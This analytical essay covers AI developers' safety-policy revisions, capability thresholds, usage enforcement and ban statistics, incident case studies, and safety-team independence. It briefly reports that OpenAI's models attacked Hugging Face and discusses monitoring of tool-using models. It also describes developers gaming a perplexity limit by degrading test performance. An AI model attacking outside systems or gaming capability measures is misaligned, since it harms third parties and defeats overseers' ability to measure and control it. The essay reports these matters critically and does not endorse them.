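Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026. The most important changes concerned the threshold for automated AI research, because the company's duties to delay and the required external review both depend on it.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant gains in what AI can do, since doubling researchers' productivity might not double those gains. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research.

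Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 18.

The July version also specified that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they merely prevent a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to a third of its normal pace without the tools, they could triple it back to normal without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and that steady progress is no sign of that. But this means the company could hand over a large share of its research to AI without triggering its duties to delay.

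In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new version is stricter because damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but looser because the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists.

Version 3.0 also stopped covering nuclear and radiological weapons and dropped hacking from a list of abilities under investigation. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for either removal. The old text had suggested limiting access to models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in the spring, soon after deleting the passage.

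In April, Anthropic strengthened oversight by giving the trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July, it stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It cited sensitive information and the company's growth.

### OpenAI's rewriting of August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it found that Astra might be Critical before it had made that update. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that finding and while its largest training run was paused, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the changes to both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. eWeek describes the framework as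 dating largely from December 2023, which understates how much of it OpenAI changed in 2025.

Critics have good reason to distrust a company that rewrites a rule just as a model reaches it. But the measures OpenAI announced at the same time were stricter than its previous practice. It had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs. It now extended that monitoring to other training and evaluations in which capable models used tools, and to all tool use by Astra.

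The announcement gave no date for the new text and did not mention the duty to halt development of a Critical model, which is the rule that most restricts OpenAI. If OpenAI improves its monitoring but drops that rule, it will have better information but will no longer be required to stop.

### How to judge a revision

Three questions help distinguish a correction from a retreat: whether the company changed the rule before or after a model reached the limit, whether the new rule required less of the company, and whether the company explained the change.

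| Revision | Had a model reached the limit? | Effect on the duty | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Reportedly, in 2024 | Removed | Yes |
| OpenAI replaces its "medium" ceiling, April 2025 | No, but it expected such models soon | Less definite | Yes |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, May 2025 | The standard first applied that month | Lowered | Yes |
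| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | No, but it was harder to rule out | Lowered | Yes, at length |
| Anthropic drops hacking and nuclear risks, February 2026 | No fixed limit for hacking | Lowered | No |
| Anthropic redefines automated research, July 2026 | Not according to the company | Narrowed | Yes |
| OpenAI begins its rewriting, August 2026 | Possibly | Stricter in practice, future text open | Yes |

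Companies usually explain their changes, so the third question rarely reveals a problem. Timing is more revealing but harder to judge, because the company decides when a model has reached a limit and knows what it has in training. Loosening a limit two weeks before a model crosses it has much the same effect as loosening it two weeks afterward. A company could remove most of the suspicion about timing by applying a looser rule only to models whose training began after it published the change. Neither OpenAI's procedure nor Anthropic's requires this.

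Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies downgraded risks just as AI systems approached them. Several of the revisions fit that description. But an honest company might also make such revisions, since people tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it.

Comparing the duties that companies added with those they removed helps show whether they are honestly correcting their standards, because honest corrections should sometimes make it harder to release a model. In 2026, Anthropic mainly added reports, goals and reviews, while the main duty it removed was a duty to stop. Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's models, but the new policy gives the company fewer reasons to hold one back.

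### Limits shared among developers

If stopping alone achieves little, developers could agree to stop together. OpenAI has offered to build voluntary standards with other developers, "with or without government support". On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on AI ability, which would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

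They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. It is a single number that any developer can calculate.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer close to the limit could make its model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI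 had just had to pause. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions.

Even with a better measure, someone would still have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and catch any developer that cheated. The agreement would also do little about developers that refused to join, particularly those that let anyone download their models.

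Anthropic's conditional duty to match its competitors' protections is a weaker form of coordination than a joint agreement. If every developer waits for strong evidence about the others, all of them can keep their promises without anyone slowing down. A joint agreement would let them slow down at the same time.

Such an agreement could be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers end up with less choice or worse products. On 18 September 2026, before Altman and Brockman made their proposal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while Altman said the work didn't need to wait for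 one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies allowed to agree on when a model is too dangerous to sell might also use the permission to keep out new competitors or delay a cheaper product. A legal limit would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. But Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because it did not expect such a law soon.

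## Enforcing the rules on users

A frontier developer's leaders approve a major release a few times a year, but its trust and safety team enforces the usage policy every day. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A developer loses a customer each time it bans someone, but a dangerous user it misses may hurt somebody.

### From an alarm to a police report

Enforcement starts with written rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including through another company's product. A student using a tutoring app built on Claude may therefore have to follow rules she has never heard of. OpenAI's policy prohibits threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to bypass its safeguards, among other things.

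Software then looks for violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The software also looks for patterns over time. Anthropic combines automatic detection with reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

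At OpenAI, trained reviewers assess the accounts and conversations that the software flags. They check the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because a classifier can't easily tell a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case to colleagues for a deeper investigation.

Punishments vary with the offence. Anthropic can warn a user, suspend the account or close it. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to help commit violence, and it aims to ban them immediately, close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reports that people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning first, then a temporary suspension, and permanent removal if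 they persist. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says the company also wants to direct these people towards help.

OpenAI added milder steps in October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

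Banned users can appeal, but the company that banned them also decides the appeal.

OpenAI may report the most serious cases to someone outside the company. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It has more discretion over these reports than over reports of child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to make once they know about the material.

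OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. These alerts seem unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alert arrived when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts.

### Who decides how strict to be

The trust and safety team controls only some of these steps. At OpenAI, a product policy team develops the usage rules, but the chief executive can announce a change to them, as he did with adult content. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team designs the detection systems. Managers decide how many reviewers the company can afford.

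| Step | Who mainly sets the strictness | What greater strictness costs |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Policy staff and company leaders | Sales to people with newly banned uses |
| Classifier | Safeguards staff, within any framework requirements | Blocked work, computing power |
| Human review | Managers, through the budget | Wages |
| Ban | Policy staff, and probably executives for a large customer | A subscription or a contract |
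| Appeal | The company itself | Customers it might have won back |
| Police report | The company, unless a law requires a report | Users' trust in their privacy |

In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The company warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. If the share was the same in the three months to June, when revenue was at least $11.5 billion, these customers paid Anthropic at least $575 million.

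That figure shows that the people who enforce the rules can affect the company's growth, which executives preparing to sell shares will notice. It doesn't show that Anthropic tolerated dangerous customers. The violations of commercial terms could have been harmless to the public, such as reselling access without permission, and the company may have identified some violators only after they had paid.

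Rules can also differ between customers. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company agree on special restrictions with government customers, and calls the result two-tier enforcement. Anthropic states this exception openly, whereas an unwritten habit of treating large accounts leniently would be much harder to detect.

Customer complaints sometimes change how a company enforces its rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that in June Anthropic agreed to tell people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. The change did not weaken the filter, but a biologist who gets a poor answer can now tell whether the filter caused it. The notices probably also help attackers a little, since they can see which wording the filter catches.

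### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier leaves a great deal of work for people. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. If a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, reviewers have to find 1,080 real cases among about 1.2 million flagged users.

The classifier finds 1,080 of the planners, but it also flags about 1.2 million harmless users. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the classifier rarely misjudges any given user, because harmless users outnumber planners by almost a million to one. At five minutes a flag, checking them all takes about 100,000 hours a week, or the work of about 2,500 full-time staff.

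A company can reduce the work in several ways. It could make the classifier less sensitive, so that it catches just 60% of planners but wrongly flags only 0.01% of other users. Or it could keep the sensitive classifier and have a slower, more expensive AI model check its flags. Suppose this second model keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 2% of the mistaken ones.

| Invented arrangement | Planners found | Planners missed | Harmless users flagged | Reviewers needed |
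|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive classifier | 1,080 | 120 | 1.2 million | 2,500 |
| Less sensitive classifier | 720 | 480 | 120,000 | 250 |
| Sensitive classifier and second model | 1,026 | 174 | 24,000 | 52 |

The second model is clearly the best option if the company can build one that good and pay for the computing power. If it can't, someone has to decide whether finding another 360 planners a week is worth employing 2,250 more people, who would cost $135 million a year at $60,000 each. That staffing decision largely determines how strictly the company enforces its rule.

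Human reviewers also make mistakes. If those reviewing the sensitive classifier's flags recognised 95% of real planners and wrongly banned 1% of the harmless users they checked, they would ban 1,026 planners and about 12,000 harmless users every week.

The company also has a financial reason to check some users more carefully than others. Five minutes of review costs about $2.40 if the reviewer earns $60,000 a year, while a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so it makes sense to check before banning the subscriber. A free user brings in little or nothing, so a company that cared only about money would let software ban free users and save its reviewers for paying ones.

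### Enforcement in numbers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January 2026 and August 2025 editions give much lower figures for earlier periods. The latest appeals figures show 42,000 bans overturned, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article about Anthropic's data by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

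| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in six months. The company may have gained users, found more networks of fake accounts, become stricter or started counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 its explanation of the figure mentioned only breaches of the usage policy. By January 2026 the explanation also mentioned breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries the company serves. The later figure may therefore include people banned for living in an unsupported country, and those bans are not evidence that the company is catching terrorists.

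新智元 describes developers who depend on Claude for work and fear losing their accounts. It considers appeals almost useless because about nine in ten fail, but most would also fail if most bans were correct. The rise in the appeal success rate from 3% to 11% is more worrying because it suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, although its reviewers may simply have become more willing to admit mistakes.

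The number of wrongful bans is very uncertain. If only the people who won their appeals were innocent, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If the other banned users were innocent as often as those who appealed, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. I suspect the true number is much closer to the lower figure, because a spammer with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Anthropic could settle the question by checking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and publishing the error rate.

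The totals also don't show how many banned accounts were paying customers, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic treats large accounts more gently. They don't show how many dangerous users it missed, either. In September, Anthropic (2026) also published case studies of attackers, covering December 2025 to August 2026, and tried to estimate how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. Case studies like these show what investigators can find, but not how often they miss attackers.

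In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's higher number does not mean ChatGPT is more dangerous, since OpenAI may have more users who upload images, or better detection.

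Over the same six months of 2026, governments made 620 requests to OpenAI for account data excluding conversation content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. Police make emergency requests when they believe someone may die or be seriously injured. These requests differ from referrals, in which OpenAI contacts the police first about a user.

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A rise from earlier quarters could mean that more users were planning violence, that OpenAI had become better at detecting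 them, or that it had lowered its threshold for making referrals.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans or of referrals by country, and it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

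OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then examined it. The company told 1130 NewsRadio (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*) that it had considered reporting the account to police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some had urged leaders to alert the Canadian police.

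Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and later called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that victims' families sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries.

In her letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so staff could now refer someone who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named the suspect.

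I think the rule was the main failure. The classifier worked, and enough people looked at the case, but the threshold required more detail than someone planning an attack may ever type into a chatbot. OpenAI practically concedes this by saying the same evidence would now lead to a referral. If the Journal is right, OpenAI's leaders share the blame, because some of their staff had read the evidence correctly.

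A second failure, which has received less attention, is that OpenAI apparently did not apply its new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun revising the criteria "several months ago", so the revision probably started before the shooting. Reopening the most serious old cases would have taken fairly little work, since reviewers had already found them. The technology also missed the second account.

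The company seems to have had little commercial reason not to report the user. A police report costs little, though a reputation for reporting users could drive some of them away, and O'Leary's letter gives privacy as a reason for caution. A referral might not have prevented the attack. Canadian police already knew the household, having visited over mental health concerns and once seized guns there, which they later returned.

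A lower threshold will also lead OpenAI to report more innocent people. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and forbade him to approach his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

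OpenAI cites a news report about this case as evidence that referrals help, and this referral may well have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged the man or treated the conversation as fiction. OpenAI should hand over both sides of a conversation when it accuses a customer of planning murder, particularly since the missing replies came from its own product.

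### Adult content and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, under a principle of treating adult users like adults. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team, told colleagues she opposed the plan. According to The Wall Street Journal, she doubted that the company could keep erotica away from teenagers and thought its defences against child-exploitation material were too weak.

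OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence. TechSpot reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Futurism. OpenAI said that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" at the company.

Outsiders can't judge the allegation. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because OpenAI could have had a valid reason to dismiss an executive who also opposed a product. But her objection was evidently not unusual, since other employees and investors shared some of her concerns before OpenAI halted the plan in March.

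OpenAI never launched the adult mode, so the dispute was about a commercial choice to loosen a rule rather than a failure to enforce one. Erotica could attract subscribers, and competitors already offered it. Revenue may not have been the only motive, since a respectable argument also exists that adults should be able to read and write what they like.

The plan was risky because OpenAI estimates a user's age partly from behaviour, which can mislead. An adult mistaken for a teenager can complain and prove their age, but a teenager mistaken for an adult has good reason to keep quiet. The company would therefore hear far more about adults wrongly kept out than about teenagers wrongly let in, and the complaints would push it towards letting more people in.

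### Grok's images of real people

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and did not check who had consented, so the number of abusive images was probably lower.

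On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Within a week, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters later found that Grok still sometimes made such images, even when they told it that the person had not agreed.

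Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and accused critics of wanting an excuse for censorship. X said that anyone who used Grok to create illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

xAI already had a rule. Its usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. An edited picture of a woman in a bikini may not count as pornography, so the rule had a gap, but it clearly covered the worst images.

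The company was also short of safety staff. CNN reported that three people with leading roles in safety or model behaviour had left in the weeks before the scandal, and that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. A larger team might have warned him earlier, but he probably would not have listened.

The speed of the changes suggests that a commercial or political choice was the main cause. Once governments threatened action, X took less than a week to go from charging for the feature to announcing a block on such edits. It could presumably have tried the same block before launch. The Reuters tests show that the technology was also imperfect, but even an imperfect filter would have stopped some of the images.

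### The filters that did not cover contractors

For 11 months, Anthropic failed to run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations on the platforms where they give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations.

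Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even people with basic scientific training who wanted to build a weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 amounted to about one in two million exchanges.

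This is fairly reassuring, but less so than it looks. The red-teaming transcripts cannot be dismissed completely, because a malicious contractor hired as a red-teamer would have produced transcripts much like an honest one's. Sonnet 5 may also have missed people who disguised their questions. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming but had expected mistakes at least as bad.

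Nobody had connected the classifiers to this traffic, so they did not fail here. The immediate cause was technical, and the vendors' weak screening made the lapse more dangerous. There is no sign that anyone left the classifiers off to save money, although better screening would have cost more.

The rule was sound, but for 11 months nobody checked whether the company was following it. Even a classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous requests it screens can't catch requests that bypass it. Anthropic could have found the gap in its first week by sending a harmless test message, designed to set off the filter, through every system that gives people access to a model.

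## Reporting lines, resources and audit

A company can leave a filter switched off for months if nobody has the job of checking it and telling the board. Whether anyone has that job depends on how independent the safety team is. Independence is too vague to test by itself, so it is more useful to ask who the head of safety reports to, who can dismiss the head, who sets the team's budget and share of the company's computing power, how the company pays the team, and whether the head can go to the board without asking an executive first.

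A safety team can be independent in some respects and not in others. For example, a head of safety who can call a board director at any time is still in a weak position if the head of research can take away the team's chips at short notice.

### OpenAI merges safety and research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams and research under one manager. Zeff reported in Wired that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

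Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

That argument is serious because much of a model's behavior comes from its training, and a team that first sees the model near the end can do little except add filters or ask for a delay. Staff who work beside the trainers can ask for different data while the change is still easy to make. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also had more success when product teams consulted them early. A vice president in charge of both research and safety can move chips from research to safety without negotiating with another department, but can just as easily move them from safety to research.

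The argument for separate reporting lines is that a manager with research targets should not judge whether safety evidence justifies missing them. Suppose safety staff want two more weeks to test a model that research staff have promised to finish this month. If the two groups have different bosses who can't agree, the dispute goes to the chief executive, who hears both sides. If both groups report to the same vice president, she can settle it herself, perhaps well, without anyone above her learning of it.

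The merger's effect depends a lot on who is in charge. Glaese had been leading alignment work, so the merger also gave a safety specialist more authority. But reporting lines usually outlast managers, and her successor may come from the teams that build the models.

Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting its safety procedures to launch products faster. Eleven weeks after the reorganisation, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Jain publicly explained the decision, so a safety finding could still stop a launch under the new arrangement. However, this followed a summer of break-ins, which gave every OpenAI executive reason to listen to safety warnings.

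### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects, such as biology and hacking, to senior staff in other teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company had described the change as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests".

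The decision to disband the team looked badly timed, because CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* puts it just days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. But Chen had sent his memo before that disclosure, so OpenAI had probably begun reorganising its safety staff for other reasons.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its article and apologised, saying it now understood that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro no longer being head of Preparedness. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

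According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff by subject. Constantin adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job, although Engadget's original article had mentioned staff cuts. The two accounts disagree over whether these people still form a team, and whether anything changed apart from the loss of its head. Engadget's correction doesn't settle this, because it followed a statement from OpenAI.

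Whether anyone does the work of the team's head matters more than whether OpenAI still calls the group a team. That work includes noticing when a model's skills in biology and hacking are more dangerous together than apart, moving testers between subjects before a launch, and arguing for the budget. According to OpenAI, Jain now does this work while also running the company's other safety work. A biology specialist's warning may have to get past both Jain and Glaese before it reaches the top executives, unless the Safety Advisory Group takes it up first.

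OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of Preparedness separately from the head of Safety Systems among the people who can propose changes to the rules. While the Preparedness post is empty, one fewer senior person can propose changes. OpenAI may well be right that the staff are still there, but the company lost the one manager whose main job was catastrophic risk.

### Computing power, jobs and pay

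Outsiders know little about what developers spend on safety. The best-known figure dates from July 2023, when OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Ten months later, the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

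The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what it bought later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that fixed amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. A company that promises a safety team a percentage should therefore state what it is a percentage of and who can check it. The extra 20% that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring is separate, since it goes to running safeguards rather than to research.

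The staffing figures are just as old. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could do most valuable work as well as people) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). Such counts are hard to interpret because a researcher who moves to a product team may continue the same safety work or may soon have no time for it.

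OpenAI's managers can also move the head of a safety team. In 2024 they moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the Preparedness team the year before, to a different research job, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head of the team moved to healthcare work in 2025, apparently by choice. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led the team for about six months and now studies AI that improves itself.

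These moves don't prove that OpenAI was punishing anyone, and self-improving AI is not a minor subject. But a team that keeps losing its leader will find it hard to win arguments with executives who have been there for years. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervisors, has a partial remedy for banks. It says that dismissing the chief risk officer should require approval from the board or its risk committee, and that the bank should disclose the dismissal publicly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company's head of safety no such protection.

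Pay can weaken a safety manager's independence even if nobody tells her what to recommend. Technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares, and CTech reports that OpenAI's sale of shares could value it at $1 trillion. If a safety manager holds $5 million of her employer's shares and delaying a launch would lower the price by 2%, the delay would cost her $100,000. She may recommend it anyway, especially if she thinks a disaster would cost her more, but the company could make the decision easier by paying her in cash or in shares she can't sell for many years. European banking law requires banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the results of the businesses they check.

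Access to the board is easier to arrange because it requires almost no resources. Anthropic already has a director who can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's governance framework does not give the head of safety a right to meet the board's safety committee without executives present.

### The three lines model

Other industries have dealt with the same conflict by dividing responsibility for risk. The three lines model splits it among the people who run the business, specialists who oversee them, and auditors who report to the board. The model became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which poor risk management had helped cause. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

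*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could divide risk management among three groups. In this model, research leads and product managers are responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, a unit outside management, checks the work of both groups and tells the board whether it can rely on them.

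A frontier developer's safety staff do not fit neatly into this scheme. They help build the safeguards, which is a business function, and then help judge whether those safeguards are good enough, which is oversight. People who have spent six months building a filter are not the best people to report that it doesn't work.

In 2022, Schuett advised against simply giving the oversight work to technical safety and ethics teams, because they rarely saw managing risk as their responsibility. Safety frameworks have since given some of these teams that responsibility, but teams that help build systems still have a conflict of interest when they judge those systems.

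Applying the model could resolve the argument over OpenAI's merger, because different people can do the two jobs. OpenAI could leave most safety researchers with Glaese, where they can influence training, and give the final assessment of each AI model to a small group under an executive with no research or launch targets. The Safety Advisory Group is a partial version of this, because its members come from different parts of the company. But they have other jobs there, and some may be reviewing their own teams' work.

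### What internal auditors could check

An internal auditor checks whether the company does what it claims to do, but would not normally decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. She might check whether staff ran the promised tests on the final version of the model or on an earlier one, and whether anyone changed the warning threshold after seeing the result.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company follows its framework in substance or only formally. Directors need this help because most work part-time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. When a safety executive gives the board an estimate of risk, the auditor tells the board whether the method behind it is sound.

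When Schuett revised that article in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit unit, judging by public information. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did have internal audit teams, but these often neglected the dangers of AI to society. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 describes legal and compliance reviews and outside audits of the company's computer security, but does not mention internal audit. The legal department helps run the framework and decides which changes it needs, so the department's reviews are no substitute for an auditor outside management.

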